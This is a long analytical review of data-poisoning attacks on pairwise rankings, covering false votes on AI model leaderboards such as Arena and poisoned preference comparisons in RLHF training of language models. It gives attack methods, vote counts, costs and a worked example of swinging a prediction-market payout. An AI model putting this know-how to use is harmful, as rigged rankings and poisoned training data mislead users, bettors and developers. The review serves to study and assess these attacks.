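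Finally, the theorem uses logistic scores instead of the ratio scores used so far, which gives i a probability of e^(sᵢ)/(e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)) of beating j. The two forms are equivalent if the logistic scores are the logarithms of the ratio scores, but Ma and colleagues use scores that sum to one in both. Scores of 0.52 and 0.14 then mean a 79% chance of winning in the ratio form and 59% in the logistic form. With these scores, the logistic form can't give any item more than a 73% chance against another, so the attacker's model can't represent a lopsided pair. The logistic formula also lacks a minus sign, but the solver in the supplement corrects for this by minimising the formula instead of maximising it.

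### Earlier attacks on learning from a stream

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) had already studied similar attacks on a classifier that takes one gradient step per example. The attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, and can alter up to K examples. The paper distinguishes between an attacker who cares only about the final classifier and one who wants to do damage throughout the stream. A ranking published once is like the first case, and a leaderboard that people consult every week is closer to the second.

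In Wang and Chaudhuri's tests on streams of 400 examples, attacks on the final classifier concentrated on the end of the stream when the step size was constant or shrank slowly. When it shrank quickly, they concentrated on the beginning, because the early examples had the most influence. Attacks that used the order of the examples beat one that ignored it. Elo also has a constant step size, so it has the same weakness to late changes. HodgeRank and Rank Centrality ignore order, so these results don't show that an online attack on them beats an offline one.

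In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) study an attacker who cannot see future examples, unlike the attackers they call "clairvoyant". Their attacker can alter each example before the learner receives it, but does not add new ones. Like Ma and colleagues, they penalize the attacker both for falling short of its goal and for altering the data, but they sum these penalties over the whole future, giving later ones less weight.

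The attacker predicts coming examples by assuming they will resemble past ones. At each step they plan several alterations ahead, carry out only the first, and plan again when the next example arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues found that it did much better than a greedy method.

They also bound how much the attacker loses by not knowing the true distribution of the data. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples seen, but it is loose. With 90 possible comparisons, a discount of 0.9 per step and 95% confidence, it guarantees nothing until the attacker has seen about 10,700 examples. The support for planning with less data therefore comes from their experiments.

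Planning ahead would help an attacker of a Bradley-Terry ranking decide whether to begin. Suppose honest judges favour A over B by 60–40, collection will end after 1,000 comparisons, and each insertion costs 0.01. After the first ten comparisons, three false wins put B ahead at a cost of 0.03, which seems low for correcting one pair. But A's lead among honest judges keeps growing, and keeping B ahead until the end takes about 201 insertions, at a cost of 2.01. An attacker who forecasts this would leave the ranking alone. Ma and colleagues' policy cannot account for the later cost because it evaluates each batch separately.

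## Tests on simulated, crowdsourced and election data

Ma and colleagues tested their online attack on one simulated and two real datasets, using HodgeRank and Rank Centrality to aggregate the comparisons. In each turn of a test, new honest data arrives, and the attacker has an 80% or 90% chance of seeing it. If the attacker sees the data, they insert a fixed number of false comparisons; otherwise, they wait for the next turn.

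The simulation has ten items, from item 10, the best, to item 1, the worst. Its 744 honest comparisons are random draws that depend on the items' hidden scores. The target ranking is 8, 9, 10, 7, 5, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, which reverses the top three and swaps items 5 and 6. Each of the 50 trials uses the honest comparisons in a different order.

The tests on real data use the age judgments and the Meath ballots. In each test, the attacker tries to move the second, third or fourth item to first place without changing the order of the others. There are twelve tests, one for each combination of dataset, aggregator and promoted item.

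Three simpler attacks serve as baselines:

- **Random** inserts any possible comparison with equal probability and ignores the target.
- **Greedy** inserts only wins for the chosen item, each over a randomly picked opponent.
- **Straightforward** inserts any comparison that agrees with the target ranking, all with equal probability.

### How much of the data was false

In the simulation, the attacker acts in about 80% of the 75 turns and inserts five comparisons each time, or about 300 in total. The same calculation gives about 3,600 insertions for the age data and 26,000 for Meath.

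| | Simulation | Age judgments | Meath election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| Honest comparisons in the full data | 744 | 8,017 | 652,817 |
| Turns | 75 | about 401 | about 6,528 |
| Chance of seeing the new data | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Insertions per turn, if seen | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected insertions | 300 | 3,600 | 26,000 |
| Insertions relative to the full honest data | 40% | 45% | 4% |
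| Attacker's share if all honest comparisons count | 29% | 31% | 4% |
| Attacker's share if only those from the turns count | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Ma and colleagues don't make clear which honest comparisons reach the aggregator. Their pseudocode starts with an empty comparison graph and ranks whatever it contains after the last turn. If each turn brings one honest comparison, the attacker supplies at least 80% of the data, so its success would be unsurprising. The supplement gives proofs and solver details but doesn't clarify this.

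The greedy baseline's results suggest that the graph includes all the honest data, not only the comparisons from the turns. On Meath, a greedy attacker with the stated budget adds about 2,000 wins for the chosen candidate over each of the 13 rivals. If the only honest comparisons were those from the turns, about 72 per pair, the chosen candidate would win at least 96% of its contests with every rival and would have to come first. But the greedy attack raised the fourth-placed candidate only to second under HodgeRank and third under Rank Centrality. These results are much easier to explain if the graph holds the full data, about 7,200 honest comparisons per pair.

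The pseudocode would fit this explanation if each turn added a batch of honest comparisons: about ten in the simulation, 20 in the age data and 100 in Meath. The attacker's share was therefore probably 29%, 31% and 4%, respectively.

### The simulation

The attack produced the whole target ranking in nearly every trial against HodgeRank. It also put item 8 first against Rank Centrality, but usually left some other items out of place. The greedy attack's results varied widely, and item 8's median rank under HodgeRank was second. The random and straightforward attacks failed to promote item 8.

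Without an attack, tau would be 0.82 here, because the ranking from the unaltered data already agrees with the target on 41 of 45 pairs. The random attack against HodgeRank averages 0.77, which is worse than leaving the data alone.

The budget of 300 is also generous. The honest data contain only about 17 comparisons for each pair of items, or about 50 among the top three items. If judges had compared every pair equally often and always followed the true order, HodgeRank would give items 10, 9 and 8 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Inserting 34 wins for item 8 over item 10 would bring all three scores to about 0.70, in the order 8, 9, 10. Another 17 wins for item 5 over item 6 would swap those two, so 51 insertions would produce the whole target ranking. The simulation's hidden scores are unknown, so the number of insertions needed there could be higher or lower.

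None of the baselines concentrates on the leader in this way. Greedy inserts as many wins over item 1, which is no threat, as over item 10. Ma and colleagues report that their attack added many wins for item 8 over items 10 and 9 in particular. Much of the attack's advantage may come from this choice of opponents, which an attacker could make from the published ranking.

### Twelve tests on real data

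In each cell below, the first number is the chosen item's final place and the second is tau with the whole target ranking.

| Data and aggregator | Chosen item's original place | Random | Straightforward | Greedy | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, HodgeRank | 2 | 2, 0.37 | 2, 0.64 | 1, 0.52 | 1, 0.55 |
| | 3 | 2, 0.35 | 2, 0.59 | 1, 0.49 | 1, 0.54 |
| | 4 | 5, 0.25 | 4, 0.52 | 2, 0.38 | 1, 0.44 |
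| Age, Rank Centrality | 2 | 3, 0.39 | 2, 0.44 | 1, 0.55 | 1, 0.67 |
| | 3 | 3, 0.33 | 3, 0.35 | 3, 0.55 | 1, 0.55 |
| | 4 | 4, 0.14 | 4, 0.23 | 4, 0.24 | 1, 0.36 |
| Meath, HodgeRank | 2 | 2, 0.93 | 2, 0.97 | 1, 0.98 | 1, 1.00 |
| | 3 | 2, 0.91 | 2, 0.93 | 1, 0.96 | 1, 1.00 |
| | 4 | 4, 0.58 | 4, 0.58 | 2, 0.87 | 1, 1.00 |
| Meath, Rank Centrality | 2 | 2, 0.93 | 2, 0.93 | 1, 0.93 | 1, 1.00 |
| | 3 | 3, 0.91 | 3, 0.91 | 2, 0.91 | 1, 1.00 |
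| | 4 | 4, 0.58 | 4, 0.58 | 3, 0.49 | 1, 1.00 |

The attack put the chosen item first in all twelve tests. Greedy did so in six, and the other two baselines in none. On the Meath election data, the attack also reproduced the target order of all 14 candidates every time, with false comparisons making up only about 4% of the data.

On the age data, the attack controlled first place but not the rest of the ranking. Under HodgeRank, the straightforward baseline matched the whole target order better in all three tests, scoring 0.64 against 0.55 in the first. This is a weakness if the attacker cares about the full order, but Ma and colleagues aimed only to control first place.

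HodgeRank would apparently have matched the target order even more closely with no attack. In the group's 2021 work, its ranking from the unaltered age judgments had a tau of 0.69 with the true ages. The three target rankings differ from the true order on at most three of 435 pairs, so the unaltered ranking should also score about 0.69 against them, which no attack on HodgeRank achieved.

### Results that don't fit the stated budgets

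The straightforward attack's low scores on the age data are odd. Nearly all of its insertions agree with the true ages, so 3,600 of them should have raised tau above 0.69 instead of lowering it.

Greedy's failures on the same data are even harder to explain. With 3,600 insertions, it would add about 124 wins for the chosen photograph over each of the other 29, while each pair has about 18 honest comparisons. A photograph that started fourth should then finish first under either aggregator, but the reported finishes were second under HodgeRank and fourth under Rank Centrality. Counting only the honest comparisons from the turns would make the mismatch worse.

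A possible explanation is that the baselines inserted far fewer comparisons than the main attack, although Ma and colleagues say the number of actions was equal. If so, the table exaggerates the advantage of their method.

The Meath results are similarly puzzling. If the lower places stay the same, the third target ranking differs from the original order on only three of 91 pairs, so making no attack would score 0.93. The random and straightforward attacks both scored 0.58, which means 19 pairs were in the wrong order. Adding 4% more data, all of which agrees with the target, shouldn't put that many pairs in the wrong order.

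These problems cast little doubt on the basic finding that insertions can change the winner, which simple arithmetic also shows. But they make it hard to say how much better the attack is than a simple one. The results on real data also seem to come from single runs, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

### What the election test leaves out

Many of the Meath ballots rank only some of the candidates, according to PrefLib's *Irish Election Data (00001)* (2013), an entry in a public library of preference data. If unranked candidates counted as losers, even a ballot that named one candidate would yield 13 comparisons. The average ballot yielded about ten, so the conversion must have left out many or all comparisons with unranked candidates. If it left out all of them, a voter who named one candidate contributed no comparisons, while a voter who ranked all 14 contributed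 91.

An attacker who stuffs a ballot box can't add comparisons one at a time. A ballot that ranks five candidates yields ten comparisons under this conversion, but only four are wins for the candidate in first place. At the average ballot length, 26,000 comparisons correspond to about 2,600 ballots, or 4% of the turnout. Those ballots would give the attacker less control than the experiment assumes, because the comparisons on each ballot must be consistent with one another.

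Ireland uses the single transferable vote, in which officials transfer votes from eliminated candidates and surplus votes from elected ones. The count uses neither HodgeRank nor Rank Centrality, so a successful attack plan doesn't support Ma and colleagues' suggestion that someone could use it to manipulate the real election.

They also wrongly describe the winners as the five candidates with the most first-preference votes. Joe Reilly came fifth on first preferences, but Damien English overtook him through transfers and won a seat. If the candidate numbers in the experiment follow alphabetical order, the four candidates the attacker rearranged were Noel Dempsey, John Bruton, Mary Wallace and English. All four won seats, so changing their order would not have changed who was elected.

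### No defence and no offline rival

The operator in these tests does nothing to protect the ranking. The honest data arrive at random, no sampler discards anything, and nobody looks for suspicious accounts or sudden bursts of votes. In the age data, 94 annotators made about 85 judgments each, so 3,600 insertions equal the work of about 42 extra annotators. An operator who pays annotators or checks their identities might well notice them.

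The tests also provide little evidence about attackers who see less of the stream. An attacker skips every turn whose data it misses, so one who sees less also inserts fewer comparisons. With a 20% chance of seeing each turn, the attacker in the simulation would insert about 75 comparisons instead of 300, and a weaker result could come from either the missing data or the smaller number of insertions. Ma and colleagues also did not test an attacker with complete knowledge, the case that their optimality theorems cover.

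The experiments lack an offline attack with the same budget, which is the most important omission for their main claim. The researchers' 2022 offline attack used the same real data and the same kind of target, but allowed unlimited edits. A fair test would give both attackers, say, 26,000 edits on Meath, then reduce the number until each failed. Since a flip is worth about two insertions in a close contest, the offline attacker would probably succeed with fewer edits. The experiments therefore support the claim that an online attack can work without write access to stored data, but they provide no evidence that it needs fewer edits or is easier to carry out.

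## False votes on public leaderboards of AI models

Almost anyone can vote on a public leaderboard of AI models, and a high rank can bring a company publicity, funding and revenue. On Arena, the best known of these sites, a stranger can insert comparisons but can't flip or delete stored ones. Arena has released large samples of past votes, so outsiders can read some of them.

Inserting votes is also harder on Arena than in Ma and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker could add any comparison at any time. Arena chooses the two models, and the attacker can only pick a winner, call a tie or decline to vote. The attacker learns which models wrote the answers only after voting.

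### Identifying the hidden models

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how well hiding models' names protects the vote. Their group includes members of Arena's team. Many models will give their name if asked, but Arena throws out votes when a name appears in an answer. Models also have characteristic wording, which is harder to filter out. For most of the 22 models in the study, a simple statistical classifier could tell the target's answers from other models' answers with more than 95% accuracy. Using answer length alone still did clearly better than chance.

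The 95% figure comes from a test in which half the answers were the target's, but on a real leaderboard the target is rare. Suppose 129 models appear equally often, and the classifier makes a mistake on 5% of the target's answers and 5% of everyone else's. Out of 12,900 answers, 100 come from the target, and the classifier correctly flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 640 answers from other models, so only about 13% of the answers it flags are the target's. The attack still works, because each wrong flag leads to a vote for some other model more or less at random, and such votes largely cancel out, but they add many more suspicious votes.

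Identifying which model wrote an answer is harder than recognising a single target model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier to choose among 25 models, and it was right about 79% of the time. They also collected 360 answers from Arena, without voting, and the classifier identified the model correctly for 328 of them. This test was limited because only three models wrote the answers, but it suggests that identification works on the live site.

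Closed models may be better protected. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested a method for identifying a target model's answers on seven open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and three closed models, which are available only through their owner's service. A quarter of the answers came from the target. When the method attributed an answer to the target, it was right more than 80% of the time for most of the open models, but only 40–50% of the time for the closed ones. A company promoting its own closed model can avoid this problem by checking answers against its own records.

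Models are even easier to identify from images, although visitors to image leaderboards usually can't choose the prompt, which should make identification harder. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 280 prompts from one such site and generated images with 22 models. By comparing an image with others that each model had made from the same prompt, they identified the right model 91% of the time, compared with less than 5% for random guessing.

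The study also reports 99% accuracy at deciding whether one particular model made an image, which is almost exactly what the 91% implies. A detector that always answered "no" would score 95%, because only one image in 22 comes from the target model. An attacker who could query only the target model did worse, detecting roughly 60–70% of that model's images at a false alarm rate of 5%. The study doesn't estimate how many votes it would take to change a ranking.

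### From third place to first

Once attackers can recognise the target, they can vote for it whenever it appears. Huang and colleagues simulated this on 1,670,250 stored Arena votes from 477,322 users, assuming 95% accuracy in recognising the target. Their attacker did not vote when the target seemed absent. They counted the attacker's votes and its "interactions", which are all the battles it went through, including those without a vote.

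| Change in the target's place | Votes | Battles |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 1st down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The model that rose from third to first was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time. The 1,668 votes are only 0.1% of the stored votes, but the attacker would need many more battles to cast them. If Arena draws evenly from 129 models, a given model appears in only one battle in 65, so the attacker needs about 110,000 battles to get 1,668 chances to vote on it. The average user in the data cast 3.5 votes, so it would take more than 31,000 such users to cast 110,000.

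The vote counts are probably too low. They equal about 1.5% of the battles, which is only the share that includes the target. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the attacker would also have voted in at least 5,000 of the other battles. The number of battles is therefore a better measure of effort.

GPT-4o already had 77,509 votes, the most of any model in the top five, so each new vote barely changed its rating. Models near the bottom had only a few thousand votes each, and their ratings were much easier to change. The lowest-ranked model could climb fifty places with fewer votes than GPT-4o needed to climb two.

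Huang and colleagues also tried having the attacker vote at random or call a tie when the target was absent, but neither made a clear difference. An attacker could do better than voting at random, because votes between two other models can also help the target.

### The Borda count and votes on other pairs

In the Borda count, a voting method, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three voters rank B first, A second and C last, while two voters rank A first, B second and C last. B wins with 8 points, A has 7 and C has none. If A's two supporters dishonestly rank C above B, B drops to 6 points and A wins with 7, even though no voter has changed their order of A and B and a majority still prefers B to A.

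Fleisig and colleagues suspected that AI leaderboards have the same weakness, because Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown that Bradley-Terry rankings implicitly follow the Borda count. The link is clearest when judges have compared every pair equally often, because a Bradley-Terry fit then ranks items by total wins. If each voter's ballot supplies one comparison per pair, an item's total wins are also its Borda score.

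In the thirty-comparison example, four false wins for B over A were enough to put B first. Six false wins for C over A also put B first, although none of them involves B. The Bradley-Terry scores become 0.38 for B, 0.36 for A and 0.27 for C. With five false wins for C over A, A and B tie.

The false votes make the number of comparisons uneven, so the Bradley-Terry fit no longer matches the Borda count exactly. With five false wins, the fit has A and B tied, but A's average win rate against its two opponents is 57% and B's is 55%. Arena's data are also uneven, so the Borda count explains why the attack works but can't predict exactly how many votes it needs.

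A false vote lowers a strong model's rating most when it records a loss to a weak model. An attacker can therefore pull down a strong rival by voting against it whenever it is paired with a weak model. The weak model's rating also rises, but usually stays far below the rival's.

Real elections provide some evidence that people exploit this. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and Fleisig and colleagues cite Benjamin Reilly's finding that strategic voting and nominating extra candidates both occurred there and worked.

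### Voting in every battle

Arena had more than 190 models when Min and colleagues studied it, so an average target appeared in only about 1% of battles. Their "omnipresent" attacker therefore also votes in the other 99%. In one version of the attack, the attacker has the full voting history, recalculates the ratings for each possible vote, and chooses the vote that most helps the target against the model just above it. In the other, the attacker has only the published ratings and estimates the effect of a vote with a single Elo-style update.

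They vary four features of the threat model:

- whether the attacker has past votes or only the published ratings
- whether the models' names are visible
- whether the attacker knows how the site chooses pairs
- whether other people are voting at the same time

In the easiest case, the attacker knows everything and nobody else is voting. The table shows the average gain after 20,000 new votes for six models that started around 92nd out of 129. The ranges cover the different versions of each attack.

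| Condition | Votes strategically only when the target appears | Votes strategically in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest case | 2 to 5 places | 10 places |
| Half of the battles unidentified | 0 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Target never appears | −3 to 0 | 5 to 6 |
| 100,000 honest votes arrive as well | 2 to 4 | 8 to 10 |

The third row is the clearest confirmation of the Borda argument, since the target gained five or six places without taking part in any new battles. The last row is weaker evidence that the attack withstands honest voting than Min and colleagues take it to be, because the additional 100,000 votes increased the stored history of about 1.5 million by less than 7%. Honest votes would dilute the attack much more on a site that kept collecting them for a year.

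The paper's abstract mentions improving rankings with "only hundreds" of votes, but the smallest attack for which it reports an average used 5,000. Those votes raised the target by five places, or about one place per 1,000 votes. Models near the top hardly moved. With 22 other targets, many of them stronger, voting in every battle gained two places on average, compared with about one place for voting only when the target appeared.

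GPT-4o was also third in this study, so the results can be compared directly. Huang and colleagues needed 60,000 battles to move it to second. In Min and colleagues' tests, 20,000 votes across all battles were enough for one version of the omnipresent attack but not the other, and voting only when the target appeared left it third. Using the other battles therefore seems to make the attack perhaps two or three times as efficient, not the hundred times that the 1% figure might suggest. Most battles between two other models have only a small effect on the target's place.

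Min and colleagues also simulated conditions on the real site, where the names are hidden, the attacker doesn't know how the site draws pairs, and other people are voting. This smaller test used 25 models and about 23,000 votes. The version of the attack that used only the published ratings raised four targets by just under three places on average. Voting only when the target appeared raised them by just under two, even though the simulation assumed the attacker could always identify the target. The version that used the full voting history raised them by about five. An ordinary visitor couldn't run that version in full, but might come close using the votes that Arena has released.

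### Gains of up to twenty places

Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller public dataset from Arena, with about 100,000 votes on 55 models. They allowed up to 10,000 false votes, or 10% of the data. An attack that recalculated the ratings before every vote, as Min and colleagues did, raised one model by 20 places and 23 models by more than ten. Every model below second place could gain at least one place.

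In a much simpler attack, the attacker votes for the target if it appears and otherwise votes for the worse of the two answers. This requires no calculation, and the target is the only model the attacker has to identify. The largest gain in tests was 15 places, compared with 20 for the more elaborate method. The simpler attack worked better near the top of the ranking, where it could bring 15 different models into the top five, compared with eight. The more elaborate method picks the best vote each time, but evidently those votes can still be poor choices over a whole campaign.

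How far a model could rise depended most on how many others were just above it. A small increase in rating can move a model past ten others if they are all within a few points above it, but may not move it up at all if the next model is far ahead. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

Fleisig and colleagues tested how the attack scales by varying the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size. False votes equal to 10% of the data gave roughly the same gain at every size, so the number of false votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. They made the largest datasets by resampling old votes, so the range of genuinely new data is narrow. But the result agrees with the arithmetic for two items, where the share of false votes needed to reverse a lead doesn't depend on the total number of votes.

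Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes. If the same proportions hold, gaining two or three places there would take up to 100,000 false votes, and the largest gains would take around 500,000. Some of Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have only about 100,000 votes, so they are much easier targets.

These estimates assume the attacker can identify the models. An outsider would often misidentify a closed model and vote for the wrong one. Arena now lists about 300 models, so the target also appears less often than it would among 55.

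### Changing a ranking with honest votes

An attacker can also bias the stream of votes without casting a false one. If a model is unusually good at some language or subject, its supporters can submit many questions of that kind and vote sincerely. In Fleisig and colleagues' tests, this moved models up by as many as 15 places, with one rising from 33rd to 18th because of its answers in Hungarian.

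A company can also submit extra models. Copies of a model that loses to the target but beats the target's rivals make the target look better. Ten copies raised some models by up to 15 places, though most gained between one and seven. When Fleisig and colleagues combined extra models with selected questions, one model gained 45 places, but only nine gained more than ten places.

AI models have strengths and weaknesses that a single score can't capture, so the choice of questions and opponents can bias the ranking. If the Bradley-Terry model described people's preferences perfectly, neither method would introduce a bias, because each AI model would have one fixed strength, whatever the question or opponent. A filter for false votes wouldn't catch these attacks, because the votes are honest.

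### Why the counts differ

The published figures range from a handful of votes to hundreds of thousands of battles, but much of the disagreement disappears when the figures are converted to the same units. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their votes correspond to what Huang and colleagues call interactions.

| Study | Stored votes | Models | Change in place | Battles used | Battles as a share of stored votes |
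|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.67 million | 129 | 3rd to 1st | 110,000 | 6.6% |
| Min and colleagues | about 1.5 million | 129 | about 92nd to 82nd | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| Fleisig and colleagues | about 100,000 | 55 | up to 20 places | up to 10,000 | up to 10% |

All three attacks involve between about 1% and 10% of the data. The remaining differences in their results come largely from their targets. Gaining ten places in the crowded middle of a ranking can be easier than gaining two at the top, where models often have more votes and sometimes larger gaps between them. "Up to 20 places" is also the largest gain among 55 models, not a typical one.

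Shares are also more useful than raw counts for judging a leaderboard that has grown. An attacker is shown the target model about as often as honest visitors are, so if the site adds more models, the target's honest votes and the attacker's chances to vote on it fall together. The number of battles an attacker needs therefore depends on the total number of votes. With five million votes instead of 1.67 million, and similar gaps between the models, moving a third-placed model to first by Huang and colleagues' method would take about 330,000 battles.

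The explanation is different for the nine insertions with which Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the leader. Their attacker could choose both models in each comparison, which a visitor to Arena can't do. If the site drew evenly from 129 models, a particular pair would come up once in 8,256 battles on average. Nine votes on that pair would then take about 74,000 battles, close to Huang and colleagues' figure.

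This widens the gap between online and offline attacks. Flipping three votes was enough on the same sample, so when the site chooses the pairs, a stranger may need tens of thousands of battles to match the effect of a few edits by an insider.

### Live incidents and money

All of these vote counts come from simulations on stored data. None of the groups tried to change a live ranking, since that would have corrupted a resource other people use. The simulations mostly leave out a site's measures to detect or slow down attackers, and Arena already had some of these when Huang and colleagues did their work.

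Arena's operators wrote in a January 2025 note to that paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that none had occurred, because a careful attacker would spread false votes over many accounts and sometimes vote honestly. Arena still lets anyone sign up for free, but no public report of false votes moving a live AI leaderboard seems to have appeared since the note.

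The best-known controversy on the live site involved votes that were presumably genuine. In 2025, Meta's Llama 4 did very well on the leaderboard, but, as the software developer Simon Willison recounts, people had voted on a different version from the one Meta released to the public. Willison writes that this drew attention to Arena's policy of letting companies test unreleased models there anonymously.

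People also bet on the rankings. Kalshi and Polymarket both offer contracts on the "best AI model" that pay out based on Arena's text leaderboard, according to DeFi Rate, a site that covers prediction markets. In June 2026, Struct's page of Polymarket data, *will xai have a 1 ai model this year*, listed $1.83 million in trades on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month. That figure counts every trade, so it overstates what a manipulator could win, but even someone with no connection to an AI company could profit from a change at the top.

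Some terms of these bets would help an attacker. Struct's *will xai have the top ai model on october 31* gives the rule for a market that closed in October 2025: the company with the highest score at noon Eastern time on 31 October wins. An attacker who knows the deadline needs to hold the lead only at that moment, and honest votes can restore the true order afterwards without affecting the payout.

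Some bets can be won without changing a model's rank. Traders put $189,000 into a Polymarket question on whether the next of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models would enter the leaderboard with a score of at least 1,540. The market settled on "yes" for 1,530 and "no" for 1,540, so ten more points would have changed the second result. A new model's score is unusually easy to move because it has few votes. By a rough calculation, about 180 false wins would add ten points to the score of a model that has won 60% of 5,000 votes. The attacker would still have to recognise the new model and wait for it to appear, but Arena can show new models more often than others. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this.

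## False comparisons in the data that train language models

Arena's visitors compare models that companies have already trained. Companies also collect comparisons to train models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the company trains its model to give more answers like the preferred ones. A false comparison in this data can change a model's answers, not just its place in a ranking.

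### From comparisons to a scoring function

Judges rarely compare the same two answers twice, so giving each answer its own Bradley-Terry score would be of little use. Developers instead train a reward model, usually another language model, that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). Training minimises the sum, over all comparisons, of

−log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) ),

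where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is maximum likelihood for the Bradley-Terry model, with r as the logarithm of the score. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe reward models of this kind for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers with high scores. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and fits the chat model to the comparisons directly.

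A ranking covers only the items in it, but a reward model can score answers that nobody has compared. Suppose a simple reward model scores answers only by whether they flatter the user. Across 100 prompts, honest judges prefer the unflattering answer 60 times, so the fitted model scores flattering answers 0.41 lower (the logarithm of 60/40). If an attacker adds 21 comparisons in which flattery wins, on 21 new prompts, the refitted model scores flattering answers higher on every prompt. Even if the new prompts were all about cooking, the change would also affect answers about medicine. A real reward model has billions of parameters and can score flattery differently in the two subjects, so only experiments can show how far the effect of a false comparison spreads.

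Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse DPO for models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that flipping a comparison shifts the training gradient by the same amount whatever the model has learned. But their formulas imply that an inserted comparison has less effect the more the model already agrees with it, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking.

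### Who can add a false comparison

| Who | What they can see | What they can write |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | The assigned conversations and answers | Choices, and sometimes prompts or rewritten answers |
| User of a product | Their own conversations | Prompts and ratings |
| Contributor to an open dataset | The data already published | Prompts, answers and choices |

Paid annotators usually work through crowdwork platforms or contractors, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Meta's annotators see a character's description, the conversation so far and the latest answers. They pick the more engaging answer, and in some tasks they hold the conversation themselves or rewrite a poor answer. Annotators who can rewrite answers can put their own text into the training data, which gives them much more power than picking between answers does.

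Users can influence training by rating answers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT learns from people's conversations unless they opt out, and that they can still rate answers if they do. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* says that the company may train on rated conversations and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. This protects privacy, but any search for accounts with suspicious voting patterns must come first.

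A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, but it can serve a similar purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would get a "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% of their million training examples. This gave each message with a reaction about 110 times the weight of a message without one, which would also give false reactions more influence.

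Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", but they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety score to limit the harm. In a live test, the chatbot version that gave the most weight to predicted Love reactions received 28% more of them. Users' reactions can therefore change a model that many other people use.

Meta gives users less influence over the data for its AI characters. It mostly uses trained annotators to judge answers in conversations taken from users, so users can affect which prompts enter the data but have little say over which answer wins. Nie and colleagues found that reward models based on users' reactions were too easy to exploit to be optimised directly, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

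Contributors to open datasets have the most freedom, since they can write the answers and also choose which one is marked as preferred. *PoisonBench* (2024) notes that model owners usually can't fully trace how their preference data was produced. Even accidental errors can go unnoticed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release.

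Someone who assigns answers to judges can also bias the result without any false judgments. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) used real judgments of whether a chatbot's answers were safe. Each of 104 people judged three answers, and each answer had three judges. Assigning answers to people based on their past judgments raised the share of new answers that a trained model flagged as unsafe from 16% to 72%. With a different split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5%. The workloads and the gender balance of each panel stayed the same, so checking them would not have revealed the manipulation.

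### How much false data changes a model

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons used for DPO. The attack succeeded in 30% of tests on the Pythia model and 7% on the Qwen model. The paper's explanation is that DPO teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, which doesn't necessarily make the model likely to produce the preferred one. The preference learned from the poisoned pairs carried over only partly to answers on new prompts.

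Wu tested how random label errors affect reward models. He trained two models on HH-RLHF, an open dataset of human preferences, after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the comparisons. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between the two answers, while halving the larger model's gap took about 33%.

Wu's results also suggest that a developer could easily miss the damage. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered one model's accuracy at predicting human choices by only 0.9 percentage points. With half of the labels swapped, the reward model's pick from 64 answers was no better than a random one. Yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

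Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This is surprising because, in Yang and colleagues' theory, a flip has the most effect when the two answers differ most. If the result holds more widely, it favours attackers, since false labels on close pairs are also the hardest to spot.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues studied an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025). The attacker can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers. The main tests used a model with seven billion parameters and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. The table shows how often the trained model gave or chose the attacker's answer.

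| Attacker's aim | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

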